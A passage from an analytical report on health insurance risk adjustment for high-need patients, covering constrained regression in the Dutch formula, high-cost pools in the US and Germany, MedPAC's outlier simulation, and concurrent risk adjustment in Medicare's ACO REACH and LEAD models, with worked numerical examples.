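| Morid and Sheng | Recurrent network with four channels | Six need levels, fifths of ProfileEntropy | None |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Decision trees | Number of paid conditions, some diseases, race, rural residence | Only by tenth of predicted cost |
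| Ma and colleagues | Transformer | Payer, type of claim | None |
| Kan and colleagues | Penalized regression | Levels of predicted risk | By level of predicted risk |

No study in the table reports average errors by need level. One gives other results by need level, and the two that report average errors group people by predicted cost. Before using one of these models, a payer would have to run it alongside the current formula on the same people, with data from a later year than the training data, and compare net compensation for high-need groups it had defined beforehand.

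## Constraining the formula to correct group errors

A payer whose formula underpays for a group can correct the group's average without a better prediction model. Payers usually do this by adding a variable for the group, but a payer may have the information for only a small share of its members, or the variable might reward the wrong behavior. The Dutch formula for 2015, for example, underpaid by 1,231 euros a year for people who had used home care in the previous year. According to *Improving risk equalization with constrained regression* (van Kleef, McGuire and colleagues, 2016), the health minister considered a home care variable inappropriate because it would encourage overuse of home care.

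Constrained regression avoids both problems. It keeps the formula's existing variables but sets their weights so that the group's average payment reaches a chosen level. The payer uses group membership to fit the formula, but not to calculate a person's payment.

### Moving money through an existing flag

Suppose a formula has one variable, a yes-or-no flag for a certain diagnosis. Of 1,000 people, 800 do not have the flag and cost $3,000 each. Of the 200 who have it, 150 cost $8,000 each and 50 frail people cost $16,000 each. A formula fitted by least squares pays $10,000 for everyone with the flag, which is right on average for the 200 but $6,000 too little for each frail person.

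The formula cannot distinguish frail people from the others with the flag, so it can pay more for the frail only by paying more for all 200 people with the flag. Halving the gap means paying $13,000 for each of the 200. With a fixed budget of $4.4 million, that leaves $1.8 million for the other 800 people, or $2,250 each. The table shows payments, with the over- or underpayment in parentheses.

| Group | Actual cost | Least squares | Half the gap closed | Whole gap closed |
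|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 frail people with the flag | $16,000 | $10,000 (−$6,000) | $13,000 (−$3,000) | $16,000 ($0) |
| 150 others with the flag | $8,000 | $10,000 (+$2,000) | $13,000 (+$5,000) | $16,000 (+$8,000) |
| 800 people without the flag | $3,000 | $3,000 ($0) | $2,250 (−$750) | $1,500 (−$1,500) |

When the gap is halved, the formula overpays by $5,000 for each of the other people with the flag and underpays by $750 for each healthy person. Measured by the sum of all over- and underpayments, the correction does more harm than good, because the sum rises from $600,000 under least squares to $1.5 million with half the gap closed and $2.4 million with all of it closed.

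The example is a hard case because only a quarter of the people with the flag are frail, so most of the extra money goes to people who are not, and because the payments for healthy people were exactly right to begin with. In real formulas, healthy people often start out overpaid, so the first cuts to their payments correct an error. Real formulas also have many flags, so most of the increase can go to the flags that are most common in the underpaid group.

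### The constraint, the penalty and the adjustment

As before, Y is a person's actual cost and P the predicted cost. C is the group's mean actual cost, P₀ is its mean prediction under ordinary least squares, and α is the share of the gap that the payer decides to leave. Constrained regression chooses the weights that

minimize Σ(Y − P)²

subject to: mean of P in the group = C − α × (C − P₀), and ΣP = ΣY over everyone.

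In the example, α is 0.5 and the target is $16,000 − 0.5 × $6,000 = $13,000. If α is 1, the result is ordinary least squares, and if α is 0, the gap disappears. The second condition holds the budget fixed. Without this condition, the formula would pay $13,000 per person with the flag and still $3,000 per person without the flag, and total spending would rise by 14 percent.

The group's mean prediction is the sum of the weights, each multiplied by the share of the group that has that flag. The payer therefore needs only those shares and the group's mean cost to set the constraint. Van Kleef and colleagues point out that a good sample can provide both, so the payer can use a survey of some members to correct a formula that covers all of them.

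A penalty makes the gap costly without fixing its size. The weights then minimize

Σ(Y − P)² + λ × (C − mean of P in the group)²

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on the group. In the example, raising the payment for people with the flag by d dollars, with the budget fixed, adds 250d² to the squared error and reduces the gap to 6,000 − d. The best choice is d = 6,000 × λ ÷ (250 + λ). A λ of 250 closes half the gap and a λ of 1,000 closes 80 percent, but no value closes it completely.

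Some penalties use the shortfall itself instead of its square, so they keep falling after the shortfall reaches zero and can reward overpayment. In the example, d would equal λ ÷ 500. A λ of 3 million would close the gap exactly, and a λ of 6 million would overpay by $6,000 for each frail person. A payer that uses a penalty must therefore try several values of λ and check the group's average each time, whereas a constraint sets the average directly.

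An after-the-fact adjustment does not change the regression. The payer adds a fixed amount to the prediction for each group member and subtracts a smaller amount from everyone else's. Adding $3,000 for each of the 50 frail people would cost $150,000, or about $158 for each of the other 950. This is far better targeted than the constraint, but the payer must identify every frail person. Membership also affects the payment directly, so the adjustment can create the same bad incentives as a new variable. Its advantage is that the payer can choose the amount, whereas least squares with a new variable would always match the group's past spending.

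### Mental health and substance use

Zink and Rose compared ordinary least squares with five ways to correct its errors for people with mental illness or substance use disorders. Their sample was 100,000 privately insured adults aged 21 to 63. The formulas used 2015 data on age, sex and 62 of Medicare's condition categories to predict spending in 2016. Average spending was $11,520 for people with these disorders and $5,880 for everyone else.

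The table gives the best result for each method, measured on people whom the researchers had left out when fitting the weights.

| Method | R-squared | Net compensation, group | Net compensation, everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 12.9% | −$1,872 | +$293 |
| Squared penalty on the difference in mean error | 12.8% | −$1,208 | +$188 |
| Constraint that leaves 20 percent of the gap | 12.6% | −$411 | +$62 |
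| Unsquared penalty on the group's shortfall | 12.5% | −$232 | +$34 |
| Constraint that closes the gap | 12.4% | −$46 | +$4 |
| Constraint on the covariance between group and error | 12.4% | −$46 | +$4 |

The full constraint removed 98 percent of the shortfall, and R-squared fell by half a percentage point. A $46 shortfall remains because the constraint holds exactly only in the data used to fit the formula.

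The last two methods give the same results to the nearest dollar. When total predicted and actual costs are equal, the covariance is zero only if the group's mean error is zero, so the two constraints are equivalent. The covariance version was also meant to allow partial corrections, but all four settings that Zink and Rose tried performed alike. The published formula may explain this, because it compares a sum over everyone in the data with a limit calculated as an average, which makes even the loosest setting extremely strict.

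The unsquared penalty overcorrected, as it did in the worked example. With λ at 10,000, it left the group with a shortfall of $232, but at 20,000 and 30,000 it led to large overpayments. At 30,000, R-squared fell to 9 percent.

The full constraint also did less well in simulations. Zink and Rose created an artificial population, drew 500 samples of 1,000 people and 500 of 10,000, and fitted formulas that left out relevant variables or included irrelevant ones. They looked for methods that made payments fairer without lowering R-squared by more than a tenth of its value. In their reported results for samples of 10,000, neither the full constraint nor the covariance constraint met this standard, while the unsquared penalty generally did well. A strict constraint can thus lower R-squared substantially when the formula's variables are poor indicators of group membership.

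Computing time may limit the use of some versions. The researchers' general-purpose software took seven hours for 100,000 people and three days for a million. A constraint that sets the group's average to an exact figure is much simpler to solve. Van Kleef and colleagues fitted a formula with this kind of constraint to data on 16.5 million people, using a standard command in the statistics program SAS.

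### Home care and physiotherapy in the Netherlands

Van Kleef and colleagues used the 2015 Dutch formula for physical care, which had 138 yes-or-no variables, and spending data from 2012. Besides the shortfall for home care users, they studied a shortfall of 922 euros for people who had used physiotherapy covered by basic insurance. Each group made up less than 3 percent of the population. The researchers closed each shortfall in steps of 20 percent.

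Fully closing the home care gap lowered R-squared from 22.5 to 22.2 percent. The extra money reached home care users mainly because they more often had flags for serious illness, such as the formula's 15 groups of hospital diagnoses. Ordinary least squares had paid the right average for each of those groups. Under the full constraint, the formula overpaid for people in those groups by up to 1,280 euros per person and underpaid for the 91 percent of people without such a diagnosis by as much as 40 euros.

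Constraining the formula also changed payments for groups outside the constraint. The researchers used a health survey of 14,310 people to check ten such groups, all of which had a statistically significant error under the original formula. Payments rose for all eight underpaid groups. For people who rated their health as moderate or worse, the shortfall fell from 331 to 118 euros under the home care constraint and almost vanished under the physiotherapy constraint. For people without a chronic illness, the overpayment fell from 116 euros to 32 and 16 euros, respectively.

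These spillovers are plausible because sick people tend to have the same flags regardless of which survey question or service identifies them. But they are less certain than the main results because a sample of 14,310 people includes few in each group.

To weigh the gains against the new errors, van Kleef and colleagues divided the population into 64 groups by home care use, physiotherapy use and hospital diagnosis. They squared each group's average error, weighted it by the group's size and added up the results. The total was lowest when the constraint closed 80 percent of the home care gap, and closing the rest raised it. Adding a constraint that closed 20 percent of the physiotherapy gap lowered the total by only about 1 percent. The best percentage depends on this choice of groups, so another payer cannot simply copy it.

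### A constraint based on self-reported health

*Incorporating self-reported health measures in risk equalization through constrained regression* is a Dutch study more closely related to high-need patients. It linked survey answers from 379,054 adults in 2012 to their costs in 2013 and reweighted the sample to match the population. Under the 2016 formula, insurers lost an average of 494 euros per person on people who reported fair, poor or very poor health, and gained an average of 156 euros per person on those who reported good or very good health.

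Closing both gaps lowered R-squared from 27.9 to 27.6 percent. It also helped most groups with chronic conditions, although some ended up overpaid:

| Group in the survey | Least squares | 60 percent of the gap closed | Whole gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or more chronic conditions | −€427 | −€36 | +€226 |
| Ever had diabetes | −€192 | +€246 | +€538 |
| Ever had a stroke | −€811 | −€435 | −€184 |
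| No chronic condition | +€178 | +€35 | −€60 |

The constraint overcorrected for people with diabetes. Their original shortfall was modest, but they often have flags whose weights the constraint raised. The formula still underpaid for people who had had a stroke, even after the constraint closed the whole gap for poor health.

Across the whole population, the full constraint overpaid by 548 euros on average for people with a recorded illness, meaning at least one of the formula's seven kinds of illness flag. It underpaid by 183 euros for people without one. Splitting the survey groups by these flags reveals a more serious problem:

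| Self-reported health | Recorded illness | Least squares | Whole gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair or worse | Yes | −€455 | +€356 |
| Fair or worse | No | −€564 | −€608 |
| Good or better | Yes | +€479 | +€802 |
| Good or better | No | +€72 | −€209 |

People in poor health without a flag had the largest shortfall at the start, and the constraint increased it. These people, fewer than one in ten adults, are the ones whose poor health the formula does not capture. The average error for everyone in poor health reached zero only because overpayments for those with a flag offset underpayments for those without one. An auditor who checked only the group named in the constraint would miss the increased shortfall among people without a flag.

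The study added up the absolute errors of these four groups. A 40 percent correction gave the lowest total of the five levels tested, 19 percent below ordinary least squares. Corrections of 80 and 100 percent were worse than no correction. Each group's average changes linearly as the constraint tightens, so the published figures suggest that the true minimum is near 26 percent. At that point the formula no longer overpays for healthy people without a flag, and correcting further would underpay for them.

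The result also depends on how much weight a regulator gives each error. When the researchers counted underpayments twice as heavily as overpayments and gave more weight to high-cost groups, the best of the tested levels rose to 60 percent.

### The Dutch national formula

The Netherlands has used a constraint of this kind in its formula for physical care since 2024. The design came from a study for the health ministry, *Constrained regression als schattingsmethode voor de risicoverevening* (van Kleef, van Vliet and colleagues, 2023). The study defined poor health in four ways, using family doctors' diagnoses, drug costs, family doctor costs or total costs in the previous year. The average difference in net compensation between the healthy and unhealthy groups ranged from 124 to 341 euros per person, depending on the definition. For each definition, the researchers tested correcting half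 of the difference and all of it.

All eight versions moved money from healthy to chronically ill people, and R-squared fell by 0.01 to 0.06 percentage points. A constraint based on one definition also reduced the errors under the other three. But two of the full corrections sharply increased the number of people with negative predicted costs, a sign that the formula had cut the weights for healthy people too far.

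The researchers judged that a full correction based on drug costs was the most suitable. In this correction, the unhealthy group is people whose outpatient drug costs were in the top quarter in at least one of the three previous years, about 31 percent of the population. The formula's average payment must be correct both for this group and for everyone else.

In 2022 and 2023, the same drug cost groups had been ordinary variables in the formula. Either approach makes the average error zero for the two drug cost groups, but the effects on other people differ. A variable for high drug cost takes over some of the weight of related illness flags, whereas a constraint has no weight, so the weights of those flags must rise. The variable increased the total amount redistributed by 207 million euros and the constraint by 1,189 million, compared with a formula that ignored the drug cost groups. On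 balance, the constraint corrected group errors better, though the researchers note that this judgment depends on which groups count and how much.

The follow-up study *Vervolgonderzoek constrained regression* (van Kleef, van Vliet and Panturu, 2024) tested whether extra constraints could repair the side effects. The 2024 formula no longer paid the right average for each age group, so the researchers required it to do so for people under 18, aged 18 to 69, and 70 or over. This left fewer ways to satisfy the drug cost constraint, so the formula relied more on illness flags, and the overpayment for people with recorded illness grew slightly. When the researchers split the middle group at age 50, predictions fitted individual age bands better, but the errors for types of insurance policy became about 50 percent larger.

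The researchers also compared other definitions of poor health with family doctors' diagnoses of chronic illness. The definition that matched best was having drug costs in the top 30 percent in all three previous years. A constraint based on that definition was the only alternative that scored at least as well as the 2024 formula on every criterion. They still advised weighing the improvement against the uncertainty that another change would create for insurers.

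In a later evaluation, *Evaluatie risicoverevening 2024 & 2025*, van Kleef and van Vliet (2025) found almost full compensation for people with any chronic condition, taken as one group. Substantial over- or underpayments remained for several individual chronic conditions and for groups based on self-reported health. The evaluation covered the whole payment system, including extra payments for very high costs, so the near-full compensation cannot be attributed entirely to the constraint.

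Van Kleef, van Vliet and Vanhommerig (2026) found in *WPR-analyse risicoverevening 2026* that payments under the 2026 system still fell short for groups defined by mental health. If better variables do not solve this, they suggest considering payments based on actual costs or another use of constrained regression.

### Spending targets by race

The methods described so far aim to match a group's payments to its past spending. Reitsma and colleagues used the same tools to set payments above past spending. They tested a constraint and an after-the-fact adjustment on their sample of 4.4 million people in traditional Medicare, with separate targets for four racial and ethnic groups.

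The first set of targets was based on estimates of what each group would have spent with the same access to care as non-Hispanic White people. The researchers fitted a regression on White people only to predict spending from age, sex, number of paid conditions, original disability status and county. They applied it to the other groups and subtracted actual spending from the predictions. The second set added 5 percent of average spending, or $417, for everyone in the four groups. That percentage came from the bonus Medicare pays plans with high quality ratings.

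| Group | Net compensation before the change | Added under the access target | Added under the 5 percent target |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | −$448 | $300 | $417 |
| Asian or Other Pacific Islander | +$1,513 | $604 | $417 |
| Black | +$691 | $518 | $417 |
| Hispanic | +$1,088 | $513 | $417 |

The formula already paid more than past spending for three of the four groups, and the targets raised those payments further. Reitsma and colleagues set the targets this way because low spending may reflect poor access to care. An auditor aiming for zero net compensation would have lowered the payments instead.

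Both methods met the targets, lowered fit by less than 0.1 percentage point and raised mean absolute error by at most $21. The after-the-fact adjustment gave every member of a group the same increase and took a fixed amount from each White person, about $68 under the access targets. The constraint instead raised payments for conditions that were more common in the four groups, so some White people with those conditions gained too. It also generally directed more money to people in disadvantaged counties than the adjustment did.

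The targets concern access to care, not chronic illness, and the study does not report errors by number of conditions, so it doesn't show that either method would help high-need patients. A payer could still use the technique for these patients, because it can set a target for any group it can define and can choose an amount other than zero.

V28's payments fall short by $2,408 per person for the 4.3 million people with ten or more chronic conditions. An after-the-fact adjustment could close this gap by cutting payments for the other 23.9 million people in the test data by about $433 each. For people with no chronic conditions, the overpayment would fall from $1,443 to $1,010. But for people with seven to nine conditions, the shortfall would grow from $488 to about $921. To avoid this, the payer would have to set a separate target for that group or cut payments only for healthier people.

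This adjustment would also reward recording every chronic diagnosis, including the discretionary ones that CMS leaves out of the formula. A constraint would avoid paying directly for those diagnoses by raising the weights of conditions that already count. But as in the Dutch survey, the people with the largest shortfall, those with many chronic conditions but low predicted costs, would gain least and could even lose. They probably have few of the conditions whose weights would rise.

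### Accuracy within the group

Any constraint that changes the weights makes the formula fit its own data less well than ordinary least squares does. This can make payments less accurate for individuals, including members of the group the constraint is meant to help. It happened to the 200 people with the flag in the worked example, and to people in poor health without a recorded illness in the Dutch survey.

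Zink and Rose's results could have the same problem. The condition categories identified only about 19 percent of the people with a mental illness or substance use disorder, and the constraint nearly tripled the weight for schizophrenia. If the whole correction had gone to the people the categories identified, it would have raised their payments by an average of about $9,700 each and added nothing for the rest of the group. Part of the correction must have gone through other conditions that are common in the group, but the study does not report how the money was divided.

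The main response to the objection in the payment studies is that the loss of fit was small, at most half a percentage point of R-squared in the tests on real data. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because payment errors of a few hundred dollars barely change R-squared. If Medicare added $500 to the payments for a random half of the people whom Reitsma and colleagues studied and subtracted $500 from the payments for the other half, R-squared would fall by only about 0.07 percentage points. A small loss of fit therefore does not show that the money reached the right people.

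A better reply is that payments must be right on average for groups that an insurer could attract or avoid, and a constraint can improve those averages even if individual predictions get slightly worse. The Dutch results support this for partial corrections. They also show that before adopting one, a payer should divide the named group into people with and without the flags used to make the correction, and compare net compensation for each part before and after the change.

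## Paying for losses that cannot be predicted

Even when a formula sets the right average payment for every group, some patients cost far more than the payment for them. A payer can reimburse part of those patients' actual costs, or base payment on diagnoses made during the year. Both approaches leave the insurer or practice with less risk but also less reason to control costs.

### One expensive patient under three arrangements

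Suppose a high-need patient has a predicted cost of $40,000, but complications after surgery bring the actual cost to $240,000. How much her plan loses depends on the arrangement:

| | No sharing | Pool pays 60 percent above $100,000 | Full reinsurance above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment from the formula | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Reimbursement | $0 | $84,000 | $140,000 |
| Plan's loss | $200,000 | $116,000 | $60,000 |
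| Plan's share of each further dollar of cost | 100% | 40% | 0% |

Someone has to fund the reimbursement. Suppose 5 percent of patients with this predicted cost end up costing $240,000 and the rest cost about $29,500 each, for an average of $40,000. The expected reimbursement is $4,200 per patient under the pool and $7,000 under full reinsurance. If the payer recovers these amounts by charging the plan or lowering its payments, the plan loses $120,200 on the expensive patient under the pool and $67,000 under full reinsurance. Its gain on each of the other patients falls from about $10,500 to about $6,300 under the pool and $3,500 under full reinsurance.

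### High-cost pools in the United States and Germany

The US markets for individual and small-group insurance have had a high-cost pool since 2018. In 2025, the pool reimbursed insurers for 60 percent of a member's claims above $1 million, according to CMS's *Summary Report on Individual and Small Group Market Risk Adjustment Transfers* (2026). It paid $851.3 million to 261 insurers in the individual market and $420.3 million to 171 insurers in the small-group market. Insurers funded it with 0.47 percent of individual-market premiums and 0.62 percent of small-group premiums. At the average individual premium of $621 a month, the charge was about $3.

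Ordinary risk adjustment in these markets moves money only between insurers in the same state, but the pool is national, so it spreads a rare multimillion-dollar case much more widely. To avoid paying for the same costs twice, CMS removes 60 percent of costs above $1 million from the data before it fits the formula (CMS, *2026 Benefit Year Final HHS Risk Adjustment Model Coefficients*, 2025). The pool would pay nothing for the patient who cost $240,000, because it covers only costs above $1 million. The 2025 report does not estimate how much the pool improves payment accuracy.

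Germany's pool for its statutory health insurers starts at a much lower threshold. The Bundesamt für Soziale Sicherung's *Verfahrensbestimmung nach § 14 Absatz 4 RSAV* (2024), the federal office's rules for the pool, sets reimbursement at 80 percent of a person's costs above the threshold. The threshold was €100,000 in 2021, the pool's first year, and has since followed the growth in spending per person. The office can calculate the threshold only from final accounts, so insurers do not know the exact figure until the following year. At the 2021 threshold, an insurer would receive €112,000 for a patient who cost €240,000.

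*Gutachten zu den Wirkungen des Risikostrukturausgleichs im korrigierten Jahresausgleich 2021* (Drösler, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), written for the health ministry, compares payments for 2021 with and without the pool. The 0.15 percent of insured people who cost more than €100,000 accounted for 8.5 percent of spending. The pool reimbursed €6.9 billion, about 3 percent of all payments to insurers.

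| Measure | Without the pool | With the pool |
|---|---|---|
| R-squared | 25.4% | 57.6% |
| Cummings' prediction measure | 24.6% | 28.0% |
| Mean absolute error per person | €2,764 | €2,641 |
| Mean absolute error of insurers' averages, per member | €29.93 | €26.78 |

R-squared more than doubled, although the formula's forecasts did not improve. The pool pays part of the actual cost of the people whose costs the formula predicts worst, and R-squared gives large errors more weight because it squares each one. The pool reduced insurers' average errors by only about €3 per member. Those errors were already small because most chance losses cancel out within a large insurer.

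The effect on high-need patients depends on how one defines the group:

| Group | Net compensation without the pool | Net compensation with the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Cost more than €100,000 in 2021 | −€147,173 | −€93,730 |
| Cost €50,000 to €100,000 in 2021 | −€49,979 | −€51,475 |
| Three or more hospital stays in 2020 | −€4,498 | −€4,130 |
| Dialysis in 2020 | −€2,427 | −€2,350 |
| Disability pension in 2020 | −€1,245 | −€1,153 |
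| Seven to nine disease categories from 2020 | −€191 | −€169 |
| No hospital stay in 2020 | +€150 | +€144 |

The first two rows group people by their actual costs, so even a perfect formula would show large shortfalls there. An insurer could have identified the other groups before the year began. The pool removed only 8 percent of the shortfall for people with three or more hospital stays, and only 3 percent for dialysis patients. This kind of pool does little for a group whose average payment is too low, because most of that shortfall comes from patients below the threshold.

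Those patients also help fund the pool. Before fitting the formula, the federal office subtracts the reimbursed amounts from the spending data, which lowers most of the weights for expensive diseases. About €5.7 billion of the €6.9 billion came from disease weights. The shortfall for people who cost between €50,000 and €100,000 therefore grew by almost €1,500 per person.

Some of the costs that the pool covers are predictable. One disease category covers people who take regular medication for hemophilia or a related bleeding disorder, and 92 percent of them cost more than €100,000. The formula already covered 94 percent of the costs of those above the threshold. With the pool, the category's weight fell from €288,603 to €132,610, and reimbursement made up the difference. Because insurers were already well compensated for these patients, the pool mainly reduced the rewards for keeping their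 costs down.

The pool did much more for children with muscular dystrophy. For the 7 percent who exceeded the threshold, the pool raised payments from 18 to 65 percent of costs. For the rest, payments fell from 272 to 174 percent of costs. An insurer therefore has less to gain or lose from which of these children it enrolls.

German lawmakers also wanted to help insurers pay for expensive one-time treatments. A prospective formula pays for the costs that usually follow a diagnosis. If a single dose cures the patient, there are no later costs, and the insurer may never recover the price of the dose. The pool reimburses most of the price in the settlement for the same year.

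### Limiting outliers without moving money

According to MedPAC, CMS lacks the cost data it would need to run such a pool in Medicare Advantage. Economists McGuire, Schillo and van Kleef had proposed that plans give up part of their largest gains on individual members to compensate for the largest losses. MedPAC considered these transfers unworkable in Medicare Advantage, so in June 2022 it tested a version that changes only the data used to fit the formula.

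The simulation used V23 and 20.4 million people aged 65 and over in traditional Medicare who had no Medicaid and lived in the community. MedPAC fitted the formula to half of them and kept the other half for testing:

1. It fitted V23 to actual 2019 costs and calculated each person's error.
2. If a person's cost exceeded the prediction by more than $106,512, it cut the recorded cost by 80 percent of the excess over that limit. This affected 0.4 percent of people.
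3. If the prediction exceeded a person's cost by more than $25,268, it raised the recorded cost by the whole excess. This affected 1.8 percent.
4. It refitted the formula to the adjusted costs, recalculated the limits, and repeated the process until the limits changed by less than $1.

MedPAC set the limits so that the cuts and the increases each equaled 2 percent of total costs, which left the total unchanged. If the patient who cost $240,000 were in the data, the $200,000 loss on her would exceed the limit by $93,488, and the simulation would record her cost as about $165,200. But a Medicare Advantage plan with such a member would receive no reimbursement and would still lose about $200,000. It would benefit only if the new weights happened to raise its payments.

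MedPAC also tried moving 1 and 3 percent of costs:

| Share of costs moved each way | Loss limit | Gain limit | R-squared | Cummings' prediction measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 1 percent | $147,617 | $30,635 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 2 percent | $106,512 | $25,268 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 3 percent | $86,367 | $21,836 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

MedPAC interprets the rise in R-squared from 0.13 to 0.19 as a major gain in accuracy, because all of CMS's changes to the formula since 2007 had raised it only from 0.11 to 0.13. It says the refitted formula explains more of the variation in *actual* costs, which is impossible because least squares had already found the weights with the highest R-squared on actual costs. Refitting the same variables to altered costs cannot raise it.

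According to its notes, MedPAC took each R-squared from that model's own regression, which explains the discrepancy. The 0.19 measures how well the new formula fits the *adjusted* costs, which are easier to fit because MedPAC had removed much of the largest errors from them. MedPAC got the same two figures in the half of the data kept for testing. With about 10 million people in each half, a real rise in R-squared on actual costs is just as implausible there.

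The argument does not apply to the smaller rise in Cummings' measure, which is based on absolute errors, because least squares does not minimize those. The new weights might improve that measure on actual costs too, but MedPAC does not make clear which costs it used to calculate it.

The same doubt applies to the predictive ratios. For the 1 percent of people with the largest overpredictions, the ratio of predicted to actual cost fell from 6.4 to 2.0. If only the predictions had changed, they would have had to fall by more than two thirds. Adjusting the costs has a similar effect even if the predictions stay the same. For example, a person with a predicted cost of $40,000 and an actual cost of $5,000 has a ratio of 8.0. Step 3 raises the recorded cost to $14,732, which lowers the ratio to 2.7.

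MedPAC also checked six common conditions, including cancer, diabetes and heart failure, and found a ratio of 1.00 for each under both formulas. If it used adjusted costs here too, least squares would produce this result almost automatically. MedPAC acknowledges that moving more costs increases the risk that a disease's weight no longer reflects the cost of treating it.

High-need patients could gain or lose under this method. A prediction can exceed the actual cost by $25,268 only if the prediction is higher than that, so all the added costs go to people whose predicted costs are already high. The cuts apply to anyone whose costs were unexpectedly high, including people with low predictions. Refitting therefore probably shifts some money toward people with high predicted costs, whose payments were already about right on average in CMS's audits. The largest shortfalls were among people with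 many chronic conditions but low predicted costs, and MedPAC reports no results by number of conditions.

Limiting outliers could still be worthwhile if it makes the weights for rare diseases more stable. MedPAC could test this by fitting both formulas to several samples and comparing their predictions with unadjusted costs in a later year. MedPAC did estimate that R-squared would rise to 0.30 if money actually moved between plans, as in the original proposal.

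### Paying for this year's diagnoses

CMS has taken a different approach with some accountable care organizations (ACOs), groups of doctors, hospitals and other providers responsible for the cost of caring for a set of patients in traditional Medicare. CMS compares spending on these patients with a target called a benchmark. The ACO keeps some or all of the savings if spending is lower, and may owe money if it is higher.

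One ACO program, ACO REACH, has a separate track for organizations that serve high-need patients. According to CMS's *Long-term Enhanced Accountable Care Organization Design (LEAD) Model Risk Adjustment Overview* (2026), the agency replaced the prospective formula for this track with a concurrent one because these patients' health can change rapidly. A concurrent formula uses diagnoses from the same year as the costs it estimates.

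Suppose an ACO's high-need patients cost $28,000 each in an ordinary year, but 20 percent of them have a stroke that adds $60,000. A prospective formula that cannot predict who will have a stroke sets the benchmark at $40,000 for everyone. A concurrent formula sets it at $28,000 for patients without a stroke and $88,000 for those with one. Under the concurrent formula, the ACO no longer loses money just because more patients than expected have strokes.

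The ACO still bears the risk that a particular stroke costs more than usual. If the patient who cost $240,000 had a stroke, her spending would exceed the benchmark by $152,000. Bearing this risk gives the ACO a reason to treat strokes efficiently. A pool that reimburses actual costs weakens that incentive above its threshold. But a concurrent formula removes much of the reward for prevention, because preventing a stroke lowers both spending and the benchmark by $60,000.

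ACO REACH ends on December 31, 2026, and its successor, LEAD, will run from January 1, 2027 through 2036, according to Jones Day's *Take the LEAD*. In REACH, many high-need patients belonged to standard ACOs, where the prospective formula set their benchmarks. LEAD will apply the concurrent formula to every patient who meets its high-need criteria, whichever type of ACO they belong to. Patients with kidney failure will keep their own formula.

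CMS fitted the new concurrent formula only to high-need patients, using diagnoses and spending from 2023. It fitted a separate prospective formula to everyone else except patients with kidney failure. The concurrent formula has two features for people who become high-need partway through a year:

- If a patient has a health crisis in March and meets the criteria in July, LEAD treats the patient as high-need for the whole time they belong to the ACO that year. The benchmark therefore takes the March costs into account.
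- The formula has a separate term for each quarter in which a patient first meets the criteria, because patients often have very high costs just before they qualify.

CMS reports that the new formulas predict well for patients with higher spending, and that some ACOs in the high-need track may see less overprediction for their high-need patients. The overview gives no predictive ratios to support these claims. An audit would need those ratios for smaller groups, such as patients with frailty or a certain number of conditions.

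To set a benchmark, LEAD starts from what the ACO's patients cost in earlier years, divides by their risk scores in those years and multiplies by their current scores, so risk scores affect the benchmark only when they change. To discourage ACOs from recording more diagnoses just to raise their benchmarks, CMS lets the average score for high-need patients rise or fall by at most 4 percent from a fixed base year, at least for 2027 and 2028. The limit for other patients is 3 percent.

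The cap can also leave an ACO short when its patients really do get sicker. Suppose they used to cost $40,000 each, and their average score and true costs both rise by 10 percent. Without LEAD's other adjustments, the benchmark would rise only to $41,600, while costs would rise to $44,000. CMS softens this effect by exempting from the cap patients who chose to join the ACO and have become high-need since the base year.

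The ACO's share of a loss depends on which option it chooses. Under CMS's *Performance Year 2027 Alignment and Financial Methodology Paper* (2026), an ACO with the Professional option can receive up to 60 percent of savings and owe up to 50 percent of losses. With the Global option, both limits are 100 percent. If an ACO's total spending were $152,000 over its benchmark, it would owe at most $76,000 with the Professional option and $152,000 with the Global option. The rules also provide for stop-loss reinsurance, which covers part of the cost of exceptionally expensive patients, and for risk corridors, which limit an ACO's share of large overall gains and losses.

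These protections matter most for small ACOs, and LEAD makes it easier for some of them to join. An ACO can qualify with fewer patients than other ACOs if at least 40 percent of its patients are high-need or have kidney failure. It must also offer round-the-clock access to a provider who can see the patient's records, staff trained to discuss end-of-life wishes, and care at home.

### Weighing protection against cost control

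The same pool protects a small practice much more than a large insurer, because chance losses average out less in a small group. The table shows how much total costs would typically differ from break-even (one standard deviation) under the earlier assumptions. It also assumes that patients' risks are independent and that the payer recovers the cost of the pool.

| | No sharing | Pool pays 60 percent above $100,000 | Full reinsurance above $100,000 |
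|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with 25 patients, expected costs of $1 million | $229,000 (23%) | $138,000 (14%) | $77,000 (8%) |
| Insurer with 10,000 patients, expected costs of $400 million | $4.6 million (1.1%) | $2.8 million (0.7%) | $1.5 million (0.4%) |

The pool matters far more to the practice, but both organizations lose the same incentive to save. Once a patient's costs pass $100,000, avoiding an unnecessary $20,000 hospital stay saves either organization $20,000 without sharing, $8,000 with the pool and nothing with full reinsurance. If the organization must spend $10,000 on extra home nursing to avoid the stay and cannot claim it back, it saves money overall only without sharing.

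No one knows how much money insurers waste as a result. Drösler and colleagues list weaker incentives as a potential drawback of the German pool but do not measure the effect. Judging from the pool's payments, costs above the threshold came to about €8.6 billion, or 3.7 percent of spending, which limits how much waste the pool could cause directly. Reimbursing actual costs also requires auditing the bills, which the researchers expect to be a considerable burden. The first audits were planned for 2025.

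The advisory council that wrote the German evaluation was skeptical of the pool from the start, and in 2017 it recommended improving the disease categories first. It now finds that the pool has largely achieved its aims, but suggests reviewing the threshold and the 80 percent rate. One option is to reimburse different types of care at different rates, so that insurers keep a stronger incentive to control costs where they have the most influence over them.

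Van de Ven and colleagues describe a form of risk sharing that targets predictable losses better. Before the year begins, each insurer names a small share of its members, such as 1 or 4 percent, and a common fund covers their costs. An insurer would name the people on whom it expects to lose the most, including those whose frailty or disability does not appear in the formula. It would then have much less reason to avoid them, but also little reason to control their costs, even in an ordinary year. A high-cost pool weakens that incentive only above the threshold.

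A payer could reasonably set a low threshold for small practices and a high one for large insurers, since the practices get far more protection for the same loss of incentive. Even for small practices, there is a good case for stopping short of full reinsurance. In the example, full reinsurance would reduce the typical swing from $138,000 to $77,000, but the practice would have no financial reason to question any cost above $100,000. If the formula also underpays for high-need patients on average, the payer has to correct that separately. A practice that expects to lose $4,000 on each of its 25 patients, or $100,000 in total, will still lose most of that amount in a typical year, however well it is protected against the rare patient who costs $240,000.

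## Testing how insurers and providers will respond

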